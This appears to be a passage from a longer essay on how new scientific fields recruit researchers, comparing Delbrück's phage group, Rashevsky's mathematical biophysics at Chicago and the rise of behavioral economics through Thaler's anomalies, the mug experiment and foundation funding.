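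The paper was excellent recruiting material. Two people had answered a long-running question in biology with cheap dishes and some probability theory, so physicists who read the paper could see that their skills would be useful.

### How the group recruited

Until 1944 most phage researchers used strains they had isolated themselves, so they could rarely compare results. That year Delbrück negotiated what became known as the phage treaty. Its signatories agreed to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, which all infect the same strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Like a modern benchmark, the treaty made results from different laboratories comparable, but it did not rank anyone.

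This focus gave newcomers who learned about phages from Delbrück's circle a selective picture of the subject. The group left out lysogeny, a state in which a phage lies dormant inside a bacterium and passes to the bacterium's descendants, because it interfered with their agenda. *William C. Summers, The American Phage Group* (Arun, 2024), a review of the 2023 history by Summers, a molecular biologist and historian, highlights the book's discussion of lysogeny. Biologists did not lose the subject, because André Lwoff took it up in Paris around 1949.

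In 1945 Delbrück organised a summer course on phages at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. It ran every year for 26 years, and he was the main instructor for the first three. Applicants to the first course had to pass a test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, basic calculus and exponential functions, but did not have to know much biology. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction, attended in 1947. *Talking Science* (Pollock, 2004) credits the course with training many of the leaders of molecular genetics in the 1950s.

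The course was also a way into a community. According to *Delbruck*, a profile in Caltech's magazine Engineering and Science, nobody counted as a phage biologist without having taken it. Students could return to Cold Spring Harbor for later summers, go to the annual phage meetings, or work in Delbrück's laboratory at Caltech. He modelled the group on Bohr's circle in Copenhagen, where people shared what they were working on without worrying about who had priority. When his colleagues kept putting off writing up their results, he locked them in a marine station for three days, where they criticised each other's drafts while his wife Manny typed. Frickel and Gross consider such sustained meetings with potential recruits important for a movement.

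Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, brought the group unsolicited publicity with his short book *What Is Life?* (1944). It presented Delbrück's neglected model of the gene to a wide audience and suggested that living matter might involve "other laws of physics". According to *Deep Reads*, many of the molecular biologists whom the historian Horace Judson interviewed traced their interest in biology to the book. James Watson, who had studied biology, said the book gave him his image of Delbrück as a "legendary figure".

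The number of people the book brought into biology is uncertain, because the recruits were recalling their motives long afterwards. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, reports the historian Edward Yoxen's argument that readers at the time took the book to be mainly about whether life obeys the second law of thermodynamics. Its brief remarks on a hereditary "codescript" seemed prophetic only after biologists had discovered the genetic code. The chemist Max Perutz was harsher, saying that the book's true claims were not original and that most of its original claims were known to be false.

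### The Rockefeller Foundation's part

The Rockefeller Foundation supported Delbrück for much of this time. It had paid for his stay with Bohr in 1931, and it renewed the fellowship that took him to Caltech. When the fellowship ran out, the foundation advised him to accept a junior post teaching physics at Vanderbilt University and paid half his salary on condition that he could spend half his time on biology. It also helped fund the fluctuation test. In December 1946 Caltech offered him a professorship of biology, after several other institutions had tried to hire him.

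In 1938 Warren Weaver, who directed the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences section, was the first to use "molecular biology" as the name of a research programme. He wanted scientists from several disciplines to study ever smaller parts of the living cell with new physical instruments. According to Olby, W. T. Astbury in Leeds carried out this broad programme most explicitly in the 1930s. Astbury studied the structure of wool with X-rays, and his laboratory took the first X-ray photographs of nucleic acids.

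Delbrück recruited others, but he had also been recruited himself. A funder had identified the field and paid him to enter it years before he taught his first phage course. His move is good evidence that fellowships, one of the ordinary methods Muehlhauser lists, can bring scientists into a field. The phage problem better explains why others followed him.

### Who came, and how many were physicists

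In *The development of a scientific specialty*, the sociologist Nicholas Mullins (1972) used the phage group to study how a specialty forms, following it as a network of people rather than a series of discoveries. Such accounts usually have four stages, which Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* describes as a loose grouping, a network of researchers who communicate, clusters who cooperate, and finally a specialty. The dates in Hayes's memoir fit that sequence fairly well.

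| Stage | The phage group |
| --- | --- |
| Loose grouping | Delbrück works with Ellis from 1938 and Luria from 1941, and invites Hershey to visit in 1943 |
| Communication network | The treaty of 1944, the first course in 1945, and a first phage meeting in 1947 with eight people |
| Cooperating cluster | Delbrück's Caltech laboratory from 1947, with visitors from Paris, Geneva and Copenhagen |
| Specialty | Annual meetings at Cold Spring Harbor from 1950, which eventually drew hundreds |

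Any group that grew into a specialty would probably have passed through stages like these, so they don't explain why a group succeeded. They are more useful for identifying where a failed group got stuck.

The best figures on recruitment come from the course. Hayes estimates that well over 400 students took it. Of the roughly 130 who took the first ten courses, at least 30, or nearly one in four, became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. That is impressive for a summer course, although people willing to give up part of a summer and sit a mathematics test were probably already interested. Hayes says only that the course must at least have confirmed their interest.

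Hayes reports that up to 1953, about as many recruits to phage research came from the biological sciences as from the physical sciences, so the story of physicists moving into biology describes only about half of them. Some of the physicists gave up a great deal. Jean Weigle, who headed the physics institute at the University of Geneva, began by spending his winters at Caltech and eventually resigned his chair to do phage research full time.

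Physicists were a smaller share of the founders of molecular biology as a whole. Of the eleven whose training Olby describes, three had trained as physicists (Delbrück, Francis Crick and Maurice Wilkins), three had trained in both physics and chemistry, and five came from chemistry, medicine or biology. Luria, the doctor among them, had tried to train as a physicist and failed. Olby says the only physicists who had much influence were those who immersed themselves in biology.

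### The answer to Delbrück's question

Delbrück still believed in undiscovered principles in 1949, when he suggested in a lecture that a cell's ability to copy itself might be incompatible with a strict application of quantum mechanics, and that biologists might need a new conceptual language. Over the next four years, members of his group did much of the work that proved him wrong.

A. H. Doermann, who had joined Delbrück at Vanderbilt, broke open bacteria at different times after infection. He found no infectious phages for about the first 12 minutes, not even the ones that had entered the bacteria. The number of infectious phages then rose linearly, whereas it would have risen exponentially if phages copied themselves whole. This suggested that the bacterium assembles new phages from separately made parts.

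In 1952 Hershey and Martha Chase tested whether a phage's DNA or its protein carries the genetic instructions. They labelled the DNA with radioactive phosphorus and the protein with radioactive sulphur. The DNA entered the bacteria and most of the protein stayed outside, which suggested that DNA was the genetic material. Creager emphasises in *Phosphorus-32 in the Phage Group* that radioactive labels became essential tools in biology after the war. The group's progress therefore depended on new materials as well as clever recruits.

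In 1953 Crick and Watson, who had done his doctorate under Luria, worked out that DNA is a double helix. Its two chains fit together so that each can serve as a pattern for a new partner. Ordinary hydrogen bonds hold them together, so copying a gene required no new physics. Delbrück was one of the first to hear, in a letter from Watson. He thought the structure was obviously right and told Bohr it equalled the discovery of the atomic nucleus.

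Gunther Stent, a member of the group, later said that in this respect it had failed in its mission. That seems a little harsh, since work on the entry problem did answer the target question, though not in the way Delbrück had hoped, so this was not goal displacement. According to Olby, however, Delbrück and Stent appear to have been the only molecular biologists motivated by the hope of new physical laws. If the answer had required the recruits to leave phages and pursue Bohr's idea through a less promising experiment, there is little reason to think many would have done so.

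The group's shared outlook also slowed it down. In 1944 Oswald Avery and his colleagues in New York published good evidence that DNA can transfer an inherited trait from one type of pneumonia bacterium to another. Delbrück and Luria had visited Avery and knew of the work well before it appeared, yet they made little use of it. They had some good reasons. Most scientists thought DNA was too monotonous a molecule to carry complicated information, and Avery could not yet rule out traces of protein. But the group had also attracted people with problems that needed no chemistry, which left it badly placed to recognise a chemical answer. Luria admitted that he and Delbrück were "reacting negatively to biochemistry".

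### Who else built molecular biology

Stent thought molecular biology grew chiefly from the phage group. John Kendrew, who worked out the structure of the protein myoglobin, replied that it had two roots. The phage group was interested in how organisms store and pass on information, while a British school used X-rays to find the shapes of large molecules. Watson came from the phage group and Crick from the British school, and they needed both kinds of knowledge to build their model of DNA.

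Biochemists objected to both versions. They had supplied methods for separating molecules, analysing their sequences and tracing them through the cell. Erwin Chargaff used one of these methods, chromatography, to show in 1949 that DNA varies between species and is not the monotonous molecule people had imagined. He began that work because of Avery's result, not because of the phage group. By 1950 other researchers had found that sperm and egg cells, which carry half the usual set of chromosomes, also contain half the usual amount of DNA. Biologists might therefore have accepted DNA as the genetic material within a few years even if Delbrück had remained a physicist.

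The historian Pnina Abir-Am disputes the idea that physicists modernised a backward science. In her view, members of a high-status discipline used their instruments to take over a lower-status one, and molecular biology succeeded because of its biological thinking. Olby accepts that status played a part but doubts that the newcomers lacked biological ideas. Delbrück's methods support Olby on this point, since he counted plaques, as phage researchers had done before he arrived.

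Arun notes that several earlier histories, including a well-known 1966 collection that Stent and Watson helped to edit, are really tributes to individuals. She puts an essay by Hayes in the same category, which is a reason to treat his picture of Delbrück as a charismatic founder with some caution. In his book, Summers tries to correct the balance by including lesser-known members of the group and phage work in other countries, but he still ends by presenting the group as a model of how a discipline forms. He stresses that phages were the right tool at the right time.

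Biology's agenda changed, whoever deserves the credit. The *Journal of Molecular Biology* first appeared in 1959. In 1968 a British working group under Kendrew called on universities to modernise their biology teaching and the government to spend more on molecular research. In response, the Biochemical Society welcomed the proposed funding but insisted that the new subject was part of biochemistry. Olby concludes that the teaching of biology and biochemistry changed profoundly within a generation.

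Delbrück and about half of his early recruits left physics to work on biology, and physics did not need to change for them to do so. Nicolas Rashevsky, another physicist who entered the field in these years, tried to build a mathematical biology, with much less success.

### Delbrück's second recruitment drive

By the early 1950s Delbrück thought others could continue phage research well, and he turned to studying how living things sense their surroundings. He again looked for the simplest suitable organism and chose *Phycomyces*, a fungus whose tall stalks grow towards light and away from nearby objects. He hoped it would lead to a molecular explanation of the senses, as phages had for heredity.

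He used much the same methods as before. From the mid-1960s he ran or took part in eight summer workshops on *Phycomyces* at Cold Spring Harbor, which drew more than 100 people in total. The new group made useful discoveries about how the fungus adapts to light and which pigment detects it, but had no breakthrough comparable to the double helix. One colleague attributed this to the group building too many models before working out the organism's basic genetics and biochemistry. *Phycomyces* was harder to breed than phages, since its sexual cycle takes months.

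Most of the people who joined were physicists new to biology. According to Hayes, Delbrück was the only member of the phage group who moved over. His former recruits already had laboratories, students and plenty of phage problems they knew how to solve.

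## Rashevsky's mathematical biophysics

Nicolas Rashevsky (1899–1972) was a Ukrainian-born theoretical physicist who tried to build a branch of biology modeled on mathematical physics. Like Delbrück, he hoped to find general principles of life and had support from the Rockefeller Foundation. Unlike Delbrück, who counted plaques on dishes, he worked almost entirely with pencil and paper. Most experimental biologists of his time found little use for his results, but he founded a journal that still exists and trained some of the first people to call themselves mathematical biologists.

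### From droplets to cells

Rashevsky took his doctorate in Kyiv in 1919 and emigrated soon afterwards. From 1924 he worked in Pittsburgh for Westinghouse, an electrical manufacturer, where he studied colloids (fine particles or droplets suspended in a liquid) and worked out when a growing droplet becomes unstable and splits. According to *Nicolas Rashevsky's Mathematical Biophysics* (Abraham, 2004), Rashevsky told a student that he had asked a biologist at a party whether cells divide the way droplets do. The biologist answered that nobody knew how cells divide, and that nobody could, because this was biology.

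His model of division runs roughly as follows.

1. A spherical drop of radius *r* sits in a liquid containing a food substance. Food enters through the surface at the rate 4π*r*²*h*(*n*₀ − *n*), where *n*₀ and *n* are its concentrations outside and inside, and *h* is a constant.
2. A reaction inside turns food into more of the drop's own material at the rate (4/3)π*r*³*qn*, where *q* is another constant, so the drop grows.
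3. Volume grows faster than surface, so a larger drop uses up food faster than its surface can supply it. When supply and use balance, *n* = 3*hn*₀/(3*h* + *qr*), which falls as *r* rises.
4. Rashevsky postulated that such differences in concentration, which diffusion keeps trying to even out, also produce forces on the drop's material. Surface tension opposes division, because two equal spheres have 26 per cent more surface than one sphere of the same total volume. That cost grows with *r*², and the effect of forces acting throughout the volume grows faster.
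5. There is therefore a critical size. A smaller drop that gets slightly out of shape becomes round again. A larger one, if its reaction rate, permeability and diffusion stand in the right relation, deforms further until it splits in two.

Science News' *From the November 28, 1936, issue* (1936) reported that the calculated drops divide at nearly the size of living cells. Rashevsky could also design drops that stay irregular while they absorb food and turn spherical when the food stops, as many cells do when they die. He claimed to have proved that division need not involve anything beyond the physics of non-living matter, but not to have explained life. On this point he judged better than Delbrück, who hoped for new physical laws.

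### Cold Spring Harbor, 1934

Rashevsky presented the model in July 1934 at a month-long symposium at Cold Spring Harbor, where Delbrück would start his phage course eleven years later. The biologists there were used to physical scientists. The Cold Spring Harbor Symposia volume *Aspects of Growth* (1934) lists talks by Astbury on X-ray studies of proteins and by the chemist Harold Urey on the biological uses of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. But while Astbury and Urey offered biologists something to use in a laboratory, Rashevsky offered an explanation that "follows logically and mathematically from a well defined set of general principles", according to his paper, quoted in Kjeldsen and Blomhøj's *Developing Students' Reflections on the Function and Status of Mathematical Modeling* (2013).

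The historian Evelyn Fox Keller has described the discussion that followed. The geneticist Charles Davenport objected that the sphere is not the most common shape for a cell. Cells lining an organ can be long and narrow, and they divide lengthwise, so a solution for spheres did not help much. Rashevsky replied that mathematical sciences have to study simple cases before complex ones. At the same meeting, the Harvard statistician E. B. Wilson warned that a science need not be mathematical and that using mathematics does not make a subject scientific.

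The next year Rashevsky set out his defence more fully in *Nature*. He wrote that a physicist begins with over-simplified cases "which may even perhaps have no counterpart in reality", then adds the complications as second and third approximations. He argued that anyone who starts from real cases in all their complexity will fail. In *Foundations of mathematical biophysics* (1934) he had compared biologists to practical engineers, who admit that pure science has value but still dislike it.

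Rashevsky was right that physicists idealise, and the mathematicians whom biologists came to accept did so too. Vito Volterra, who modelled predators and prey, assumed that a predator eats only one species. R. A. Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright, who worked out how natural selection changes the frequency of genes, began with populations that breed at random. But these mathematicians then checked how far their results held in nature. Abraham points out that physicists also expected a theory to predict new observations, an aim Rashevsky rarely mentioned. In 1936 he wrote that the interest of his field lay partly in its "internal logical consistency and beauty".

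### Was there anything to test?

The rough match between Rashevsky's model of cell division and the size of a real cell is weak evidence for the model, because he had so much freedom in choosing his assumptions. In 1936 Weaver, at the Rockefeller Foundation, sent several of Rashevsky's papers to the Danish biochemist Kaj Linderstrøm-Lang, who replied that whenever the argument reached a point with several possibilities, Rashevsky seemed increasingly to choose the mathematically simplest one. Linderstrøm-Lang also complained of undefined quantities and of a vaguely described force that acted alongside osmosis.

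The comparison of a cell with a droplet could lead to experiments, and Ralph Lillie, a physiologist at Chicago, had used it that way years earlier. He reasoned that if division depends on surface tension, a cell's resistance to injury should change as it divides. He exposed sea urchin eggs at different stages to dilute seawater, cyanide and heat, and recorded how many burst. Rashevsky cited Lillie's work but did not add a measurement that would have distinguished his own mechanism from another.

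His 1933 theory of nerves was better in this respect. It assumes that an electric current *I* builds up two substances in a nerve, an exciting one with concentration *e* and an inhibiting one with concentration *j*:

d*e*/d*t* = *KI* − *k*(*e* − *e*₀)

d*j*/d*t* = *MI* − *m*(*j* − *j*₀)

The other letters are constants, and *e*₀ and *j*₀ are the resting concentrations, with *e*₀ below *j*₀. The nerve fires when *e* exceeds *j*. The inhibitor changes much more slowly, so for a short pulse *j* stays close to *j*₀, and the current must last for a time

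*t* = (1/*k*) ln[*KI* / (*KI* − *k*(*j*₀ − *e*₀))]

A physiologist can check this with an electrode and a timer. A current at twice the minimum effective strength should need to last about six and a half times as long as a current at ten times the minimum. Rashevsky compared his formula with published measurements, but Henry Blair had proposed the same relation the year before. In 1939 the neurophysiologist Bernard Katz saw little fundamental difference between Rashevsky's theory and one that A. V. Hill published in 1936, except that Hill had included an "extensive experimental study of its predictions".

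Rashevsky therefore did produce a testable theory on at least one subject, but left the testing to others. When he spoke about nerves at Cold Spring Harbor in 1936, the physiologist Harry Grundfest told him that one of his constants would vary with the stimulus and the experimental setup. Someone who worked with nerves would probably have discovered this before publishing.

### What he built at Chicago

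Westinghouse laid Rashevsky off in March 1934, and he moved to the University of Chicago the next month on a fellowship from a Rockefeller education fund. That autumn W. J. V. Osterhout of the Rockefeller Institute told Weaver that Rashevsky was "so ignorant of biology that he falls into frequent error". Osterhout still favoured supporting him if he worked with a competent biologist, but nobody made this a condition of the support. Anton Carlson, who headed the physiology department, took Rashevsky in and then forced him out because he did no experiments. In a later Chicago colleague's version, Carlson walked into Rashevsky's office and asked where his apparatus was.

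By 1937 Rashevsky had two assistants and four graduate students, who needed somewhere to publish. The editor of the journal *Growth* thought their papers showed "excellence" but expected very few of his subscribers to appreciate them. In 1939 Rashevsky started the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics*, at first as a supplement to a psychology journal, and edited it himself. His student Alvin Weinberg recalled that Rashevsky's own papers there did not go through the peer review that established journals required, and that the alternative to publishing in the *Bulletin* was often not publishing at all. The group could easily end up writing for itself. Rashevsky's *The mechanism of cell division* (1939), in the first volume, cites several of his own papers and two from the same volume by members of his circle.

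In 1947 the group became an independent Committee on Mathematical Biology. *To understand life, throw away the matter and keep the underlying organization* calls its doctoral programme the world's first in the subject. Weaver had reservations about Rashevsky's work but considered the committee the most important centre of its kind in the United States. One early member, Alston Householder, had trained in pure mathematics and then took courses in anatomy, physiology and neurology. Weaver was keen to fund Householder's training while opposing more direct help for Rashevsky.

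Rashevsky did reasonably well on the tests of entry and retention, though on a small scale. Three of his students founded the Society for Mathematical Biology in 1973, according to its *History of the Society*, and Abraham counted more than 30 centres for the subject by 2004. It is doubtful how much of that growth he caused, since others could have built on Volterra's and Fisher's models without him, and some present-day mathematical biologists are quick to distance themselves from his. Experimental physiology, the discipline he most wanted to change in the 1930s, changed little.

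### How he lost his funding

Weaver's last grant, $7,500 over three years, ran out in 1952. He told Rashevsky that the foundation's job was to help a field in its "more adventuresome stages". Rashevsky suggested, unsuccessfully, that his new mathematics of social behaviour might count as adventuresome.

The university then cut his budget. Shmailov (2016), in *Intellectual Pursuits of Nicolas Rashevsky*, a biography, gives three causes: a new administration, the university's poor finances and the anti-communist campaigns of the time. By one student's account, a congressional committee had accused several of his staff of communist sympathies, and Rashevsky refused the university's request to get rid of them. Two government research grants also lapsed. Eight scholars protested in *Science* in 1956, after the group had fallen from seven full-time members to three. (One of them, the neurophysiologist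 Warren McCulloch, had privately put the fall at 20 to three.)

Government agencies later funded the committee's recovery. Rashevsky resigned in 1964, seven months before he was due to retire, because the dean would not appoint the successor he wanted.

### The McCulloch–Pitts neuron

McCulloch and Walter Pitts, a young logician who had come to Rashevsky's seminars as a teenager, published the group's best-known paper in the *Bulletin* in 1943. They treated a nerve cell as a switch that is either on or off at each tick of a clock. It is on if, at the previous tick, enough exciting inputs were active to reach a threshold and no inhibiting input was active. With two exciting inputs, a threshold of two gives "and" and a threshold of one gives "or", while an inhibiting input supplies "not". Networks of these cells can work out any statement of elementary logic about their inputs, and loops give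 a network memory.

McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper assumed that nerve cells fire in step with a shared clock, which real ones do not, and physiologists made limited use of it. But John von Neumann borrowed its notation in 1945 to describe the design of an electronic computer, and the paper is an ancestor of today's artificial neural networks. In Web of Stories' *The influence of Nicholas Rashevsky's mathematical biophysics*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, recalled being "very strongly influenced" by Rashevsky's 1938 textbook.

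McCulloch and Pitts idealised the nerve cell at least as drastically as Rashevsky had idealised cell division, so idealisation alone cannot explain why biologists ignored him. Engineers could build the idealised nerve cell as a switch and did not care whether real nerves worked that way. Hoffmann (2018), in *The Dawn of Mathematical Biology*, argues that Rashevsky's efforts were vital to McCulloch and Pitts's paper. It is safer to say only that he gave scientists a place to publish such mathematics, for which McCulloch later thanked him.

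### What an experiment would have supplied

The phage group's entry problem gave newcomers several things that Rashevsky's droplets did not.

| | Phages | Idealised cells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking a result | Anyone can count plaques | Some terms had no agreed measurement |
| Choosing between explanations | The fluctuation test ruled strongly against induced resistance | The model showed one way in which division might happen |
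| Common material | Seven phages and one strain of bacteria | A sphere that matched no particular organism |
| Correction by experimenters | Delbrück worked beside Ellis from the start | Criticism arrived after publication |
| Existing audience | Biologists already disagreed about resistance | Few biologists could follow the papers |

The last row matters most for recruitment. The phage course required mathematics and taught the biology, so a physicist could start with the skills he already had. Rashevsky's 1938 textbook required differential equations and vector analysis from biologists who had managed without them. Weaver had asked him to include enough background for an intelligent physiologist to follow, but Rashevsky preferred to deal with the background chapter by chapter. A neuroanatomist who reviewed the book called mathematics an instrument "that can be handled only by experts".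 In Fujimura's terms, Rashevsky had the techniques and needed hardly any laboratory, but he lacked an audience that the results would satisfy.

### Personality, timing and data

Some of the trouble was personal. Weaver complained of Rashevsky's "pretentiousness of phraseology", though he suspected it covered shyness, and Rashevsky's stubbornness shaped how he left Chicago. Shmailov treats him as a habitual outsider who antagonised biologists by moving from field to field. However, Katz and Linderstrøm-Lang worked through his theories and raised objections that a more tactful man would also have had to answer.

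Keller has suggested that the discovery of DNA's structure caused Rashevsky's collapse in 1953–54. Molecular biology certainly made his work look more esoteric, and the political accusations came at a bad moment. These events may explain why he lost his staff when he did, but Davenport and Grundfest had raised their objections almost twenty years earlier.

The state of biological data is a more serious alternative explanation. The National Academies' *Mathematics and 21st Century Biology* (2005) notes that Fisher arrived when biologists had just rediscovered Mendel's work on heredity and needed to reconcile it with Darwin. Biologists therefore already had a question that called for mathematics. Nobody in the 1930s could have supplied comparable data on the forces inside a dividing cell, so even a careful experimenter might have made no progress on Rashevsky's first problem.

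From 1936 physiologists could study nerve impulses in the giant nerve fibre of the squid, which is thick enough to hold an electrode. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used it to measure how sodium and potassium currents change with voltage, and in 1952 they published differential equations fitted to those measurements. From the equations they calculated that an impulse should travel at 18.8 metres a second, and the measured speed was 21.2. Physiologists readily accepted this mathematics. Rashevsky, by contrast, had published between 1939 and 1945 on cancer, the movement of snakes, the sizes of cities and many other subjects. Weinberg thought Rashevsky worked on so many subjects that he could hardly carry any of his models to a crucial test.

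## Behavioral economics and its list of anomalies

The founders of behavioral economics wanted to bring psychology into economics, and they argued for it with the kinds of experiments, models and data that economists already trusted. Rashevsky, by contrast, wanted experimental biologists to accept a physicist's idea of a good explanation.

Behavioral economics studies how people's actual choices differ from those of the rational decision-makers in standard economic theory. The version that succeeded began with two psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and an economist, Richard Thaler. Their target question was whether people choose as the theory assumes, and their entry problem was the anomaly. *Anomalies* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) defines an anomaly as a result that is hard to explain by stable preferences and rational choices, or that can be explained that way only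 with implausible assumptions. An economist who found one had measured a departure from a prediction that colleagues already accepted, and could publish it without first persuading them to adopt psychology.

### Two earlier attempts

Others had already raised the question. George Katona, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, was using the term "behavioral economics" by 1947 and studied consumers through surveys and detailed interviews. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, rejected the standard theory of rational choice. He argued that people cannot work out the best option, so they settle for one that is good enough.

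Simon won the economics Nobel in 1978, but neither he nor Katona drew many economists into his programme. According to *A History of Behavioral Economics and its applications* (Svorenčík and Truc, 2022), economists mostly cited one of Simon's articles, the one whose mathematics was closest to their own. The economist James Tobin said Katona put his colleagues off with his disdain for models in which people maximise utility, the standard measure of how well an outcome satisfies someone's preferences.

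### Thaler's list

In the mid-1970s Thaler was an untenured economist at the University of Rochester who kept a list of things people do that contradict economic theory. According to CASBS, a research centre at Stanford, he did not know what to do with the list until 1976, when a young researcher at a conference told him about Kahneman and Tversky. They had shown that people's errors are systematic. This mattered because economists could assume that random errors cancel out across a market, but errors in the same direction add up. Thaler found a post at Stanford for 1977–78, when both psychologists were there, and he and Kahneman took long walks together, each learning what it takes to convince the other's profession.

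Kahneman and Tversky were then finishing prospect theory, which they published in 1979 in *Econometrica*, one of the most mathematical economics journals. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses weigh about twice as much as gains. Suppose someone can toss a coin to win $150 or lose $100. On average the bet pays $25. If losses count double, its value is ½ × 150 − ½ × 200 = −25, so the person turns it down. In the full theory, people also become less sensitive as amounts grow, and they misjudge probabilities. Economists could work with prospect theory more easily than with Simon's ideas because it replaced one formula with another.

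The Caltech economists David Grether and Charles Plott had meanwhile tried to discredit a related finding. In a preference reversal, people choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they rejected. Grether and Plott considered thirteen possible explanations, including that subjects expected to be deceived because the earlier experimenters were psychologists. They ran their own experiments outside a psychology setting and paid people according to their choices, but the reversals persisted.

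### The mug experiment

In 1980 Thaler coined the term "endowment effect" for people's tendency to demand much more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Some economists expected the effect to disappear in a real market where people could learn. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) tested this prediction in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*.

Their prediction came from standard theory. If experimenters give mugs at random to half the people in a room, on average only half of those who like mugs most will get one. If owning a mug does not change what it is worth to someone, about half the mugs should then be traded. The first experiment used 44 economics students at Cornell University.

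1. The students first traded tokens. Each student's form said how much cash a token was worth to that student, from $0.25 to $8.75. Theory predicted 11 trades in each of three rounds, and there were 12, 11 and 10.
2. The experimenters then gave 22 students a mug that sold for $6 in the university bookstore.
3. At each of a series of prices, owners marked whether they would sell and the others whether they would buy. The experimenters found the price at which supply met demand.
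4. They ran this market four times and picked one round at random to count, so students could learn but every round might involve real money.

Theory again predicted 11 trades a round. The four rounds produced 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades, or 20 per cent of the predicted volume. The median owner wanted at least $5.25, while the median buyer would pay no more than $2.25 to $2.75.

Loss aversion, the extra weight on losses in prospect theory, would produce this kind of gap, since an owner who sells is losing a mug. Suppose valuations are spread evenly from zero to $9, but owners demand double. At a price of $6, only the third of owners who would otherwise value a mug at $3 or less will sell, and only the third of buyers who value it at $6 or more will buy, so about seven mugs trade instead of 11. Doubling prevents more trades when people's valuations are closer together, which may be why the actual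 number of trades was even lower.

Most of the paper consists of answers to objections that an economist would raise.

| Objection | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trading is a nuisance, or students misunderstood the rules | Token markets with the same rules, in four experiments | 91 per cent of predicted trades for tokens, 31 per cent for goods |
| People will learn | Four or five rounds in a row | No steady improvement |
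| Students bluff to move the price | A price drawn at random | 6 trades instead of 14.5 |
| Owners are richer by one mug | A third group chose between a mug and cash | Owners wanted $7.12, choosers $3.12, buyers offered $2.87 |
| People who bargain face to face will reach a deal | 35 pairs bargained over a chocolate bar | 7 trades instead of 17.5 |

The comparison with choosers is probably the most informative. Owners and choosers faced the same decision, since both would leave with either a mug or money, yet the median owner valued the mug at more than twice as much as the median chooser did.

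Like Luria and Delbrück's repeated samples from a single culture of bacteria, the token markets showed that the method itself did not create the result. They were also a well-chosen control for this audience, because the economist Vernon Smith had developed the technique and his own market experiments had often supported standard theory. Smith encouraged Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler to run theirs.

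Later experimenters used a more efficient auction and saw more trading, but fewer than half the mugs changed hands. The three researchers did not expect an endowment effect for goods held only for resale, which excludes much of what professional traders do. Owning something also may not make people like it more. In a separate study, 56 per cent of students who had received a pen kept it rather than take two chocolate bars, while only 24 per cent of the others chose the pen. The owners did not rate pens as more attractive, so they seem to have disliked giving the pen up.

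### Wanner's programme

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation helped pay for the mug experiments through a programme that Eric Wanner started. Wanner was a psychologist who had edited a cognitive science series at Harvard University Press, and he joined Sloan in 1982 hoping to bring psychology and economics together. He asked Kahneman and Tversky how a foundation could help. The Russell Sage Foundation's account quotes Kahneman as replying that nobody could honestly spend a lot of money on this. Kahneman also said it was futile to support psychologists who wanted to influence economics, and that Wanner should look for economists willing to be influenced.

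Sloan's first grant, in 1983, paid for Thaler to spend a year with Kahneman in Vancouver. Wanner became president of the smaller Russell Sage Foundation in 1986 and continued the programme there. Sloan withdrew in 1989. Russell Sage had spent $8.3 million on the field by about 2011, or roughly a third of a million dollars a year. The historian Floris Heukelom argues in *A Sense of Mission* (2012) that the money mattered less than the "sense of mission" that Wanner's careful management encouraged in a small group.

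In 1992 the Russell Sage trustees cut the annual budget sharply and asked for more work on social policy. They left the choice of problems to a new body, the Behavioral Economics Roundtable, made up of researchers from the programme. Svorenčík and Truc describe the Roundtable as both a promoter of the field and a gatekeeper.

Starting in 1994, the foundation also paid for a two-week summer camp every two years for about 30 advanced graduate students and junior faculty. The camp, which was Kahneman's idea, taught material that students could not get in their own departments and introduced them to each other, much as Delbrück's phage course had done. David Laibson and Sendhil Mullainathan, both later at Harvard, attended, as did Terrance Odean, later at Berkeley. These are the camp's most successful alumni, so their careers are little guide to those of typical attendees. Colin Camerer of Caltech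 called the foundation's spending "the best social-science investment any foundation has ever made", but he belonged to the group it supported.

Thaler's "Anomalies" column reached far more economists than the camps did. It began in 1987 in the first issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, one of three journals that members of the American Economic Association received. Thaler published fourteen columns by 1991 and a few more over the following decade. Each took a prediction of standard theory and laid out the evidence against it, so readers could see what a publishable result looked like. Thaler also invited them to send in topics. In *Becoming paradigmatic*, Truc (2022) argues that Thaler turned scattered anomalies into a story about a failing paradigm, which encouraged other researchers to imitate him.

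### Writing for economists

Researchers interested in psychology and economics already had the *Journal of Behavioral Economics*, which began in 1972, and a society that Thaler helped to found in 1982. Its members argued about whether to call themselves behavioral economists and whether to set up specialised journals. Kahneman and Thaler never published in the *Journal of Behavioral Economics*. Kahneman and Tversky sent most of their economics papers in the 1980s to leading general journals, whereas Rashevsky had started his own journal.

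In 1985 Kahneman, Thaler and Wanner also deliberately chose a difficult area to promote, research on financial markets, which many economists considered the most efficient and so the least likely to show irrational behavior. According to Bhide, in *Richard Thaler & Co*, the choice also had a practical advantage, because believers in rational markets had already built large databases of share prices and models of how much return a given risk should earn. Behavioral researchers could use both to look for returns that the models did not explain. Thaler's first column was about the January effect, a tendency for shares to do unusually well in that month.

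The reception was sometimes hostile. Wanner recalled that some of the finance papers at a 1986 conference in Chicago were "basically just efforts to ridicule" the new work. But from 1991 Russell Sage funded workshops on behavioral finance, run by Thaler and the economist Robert Shiller, that grew from small meeting rooms to packed halls. Bhide attended regularly in the 1990s and repeatedly heard people argue over whether an unusual return was a mistake by investors or fair payment for risk. He thinks nobody can settle the argument, because people disagree about what counts as risk. Behavioral researchers got into finance by using economists' own methods, but those methods did not give them a test as clean as the token markets.

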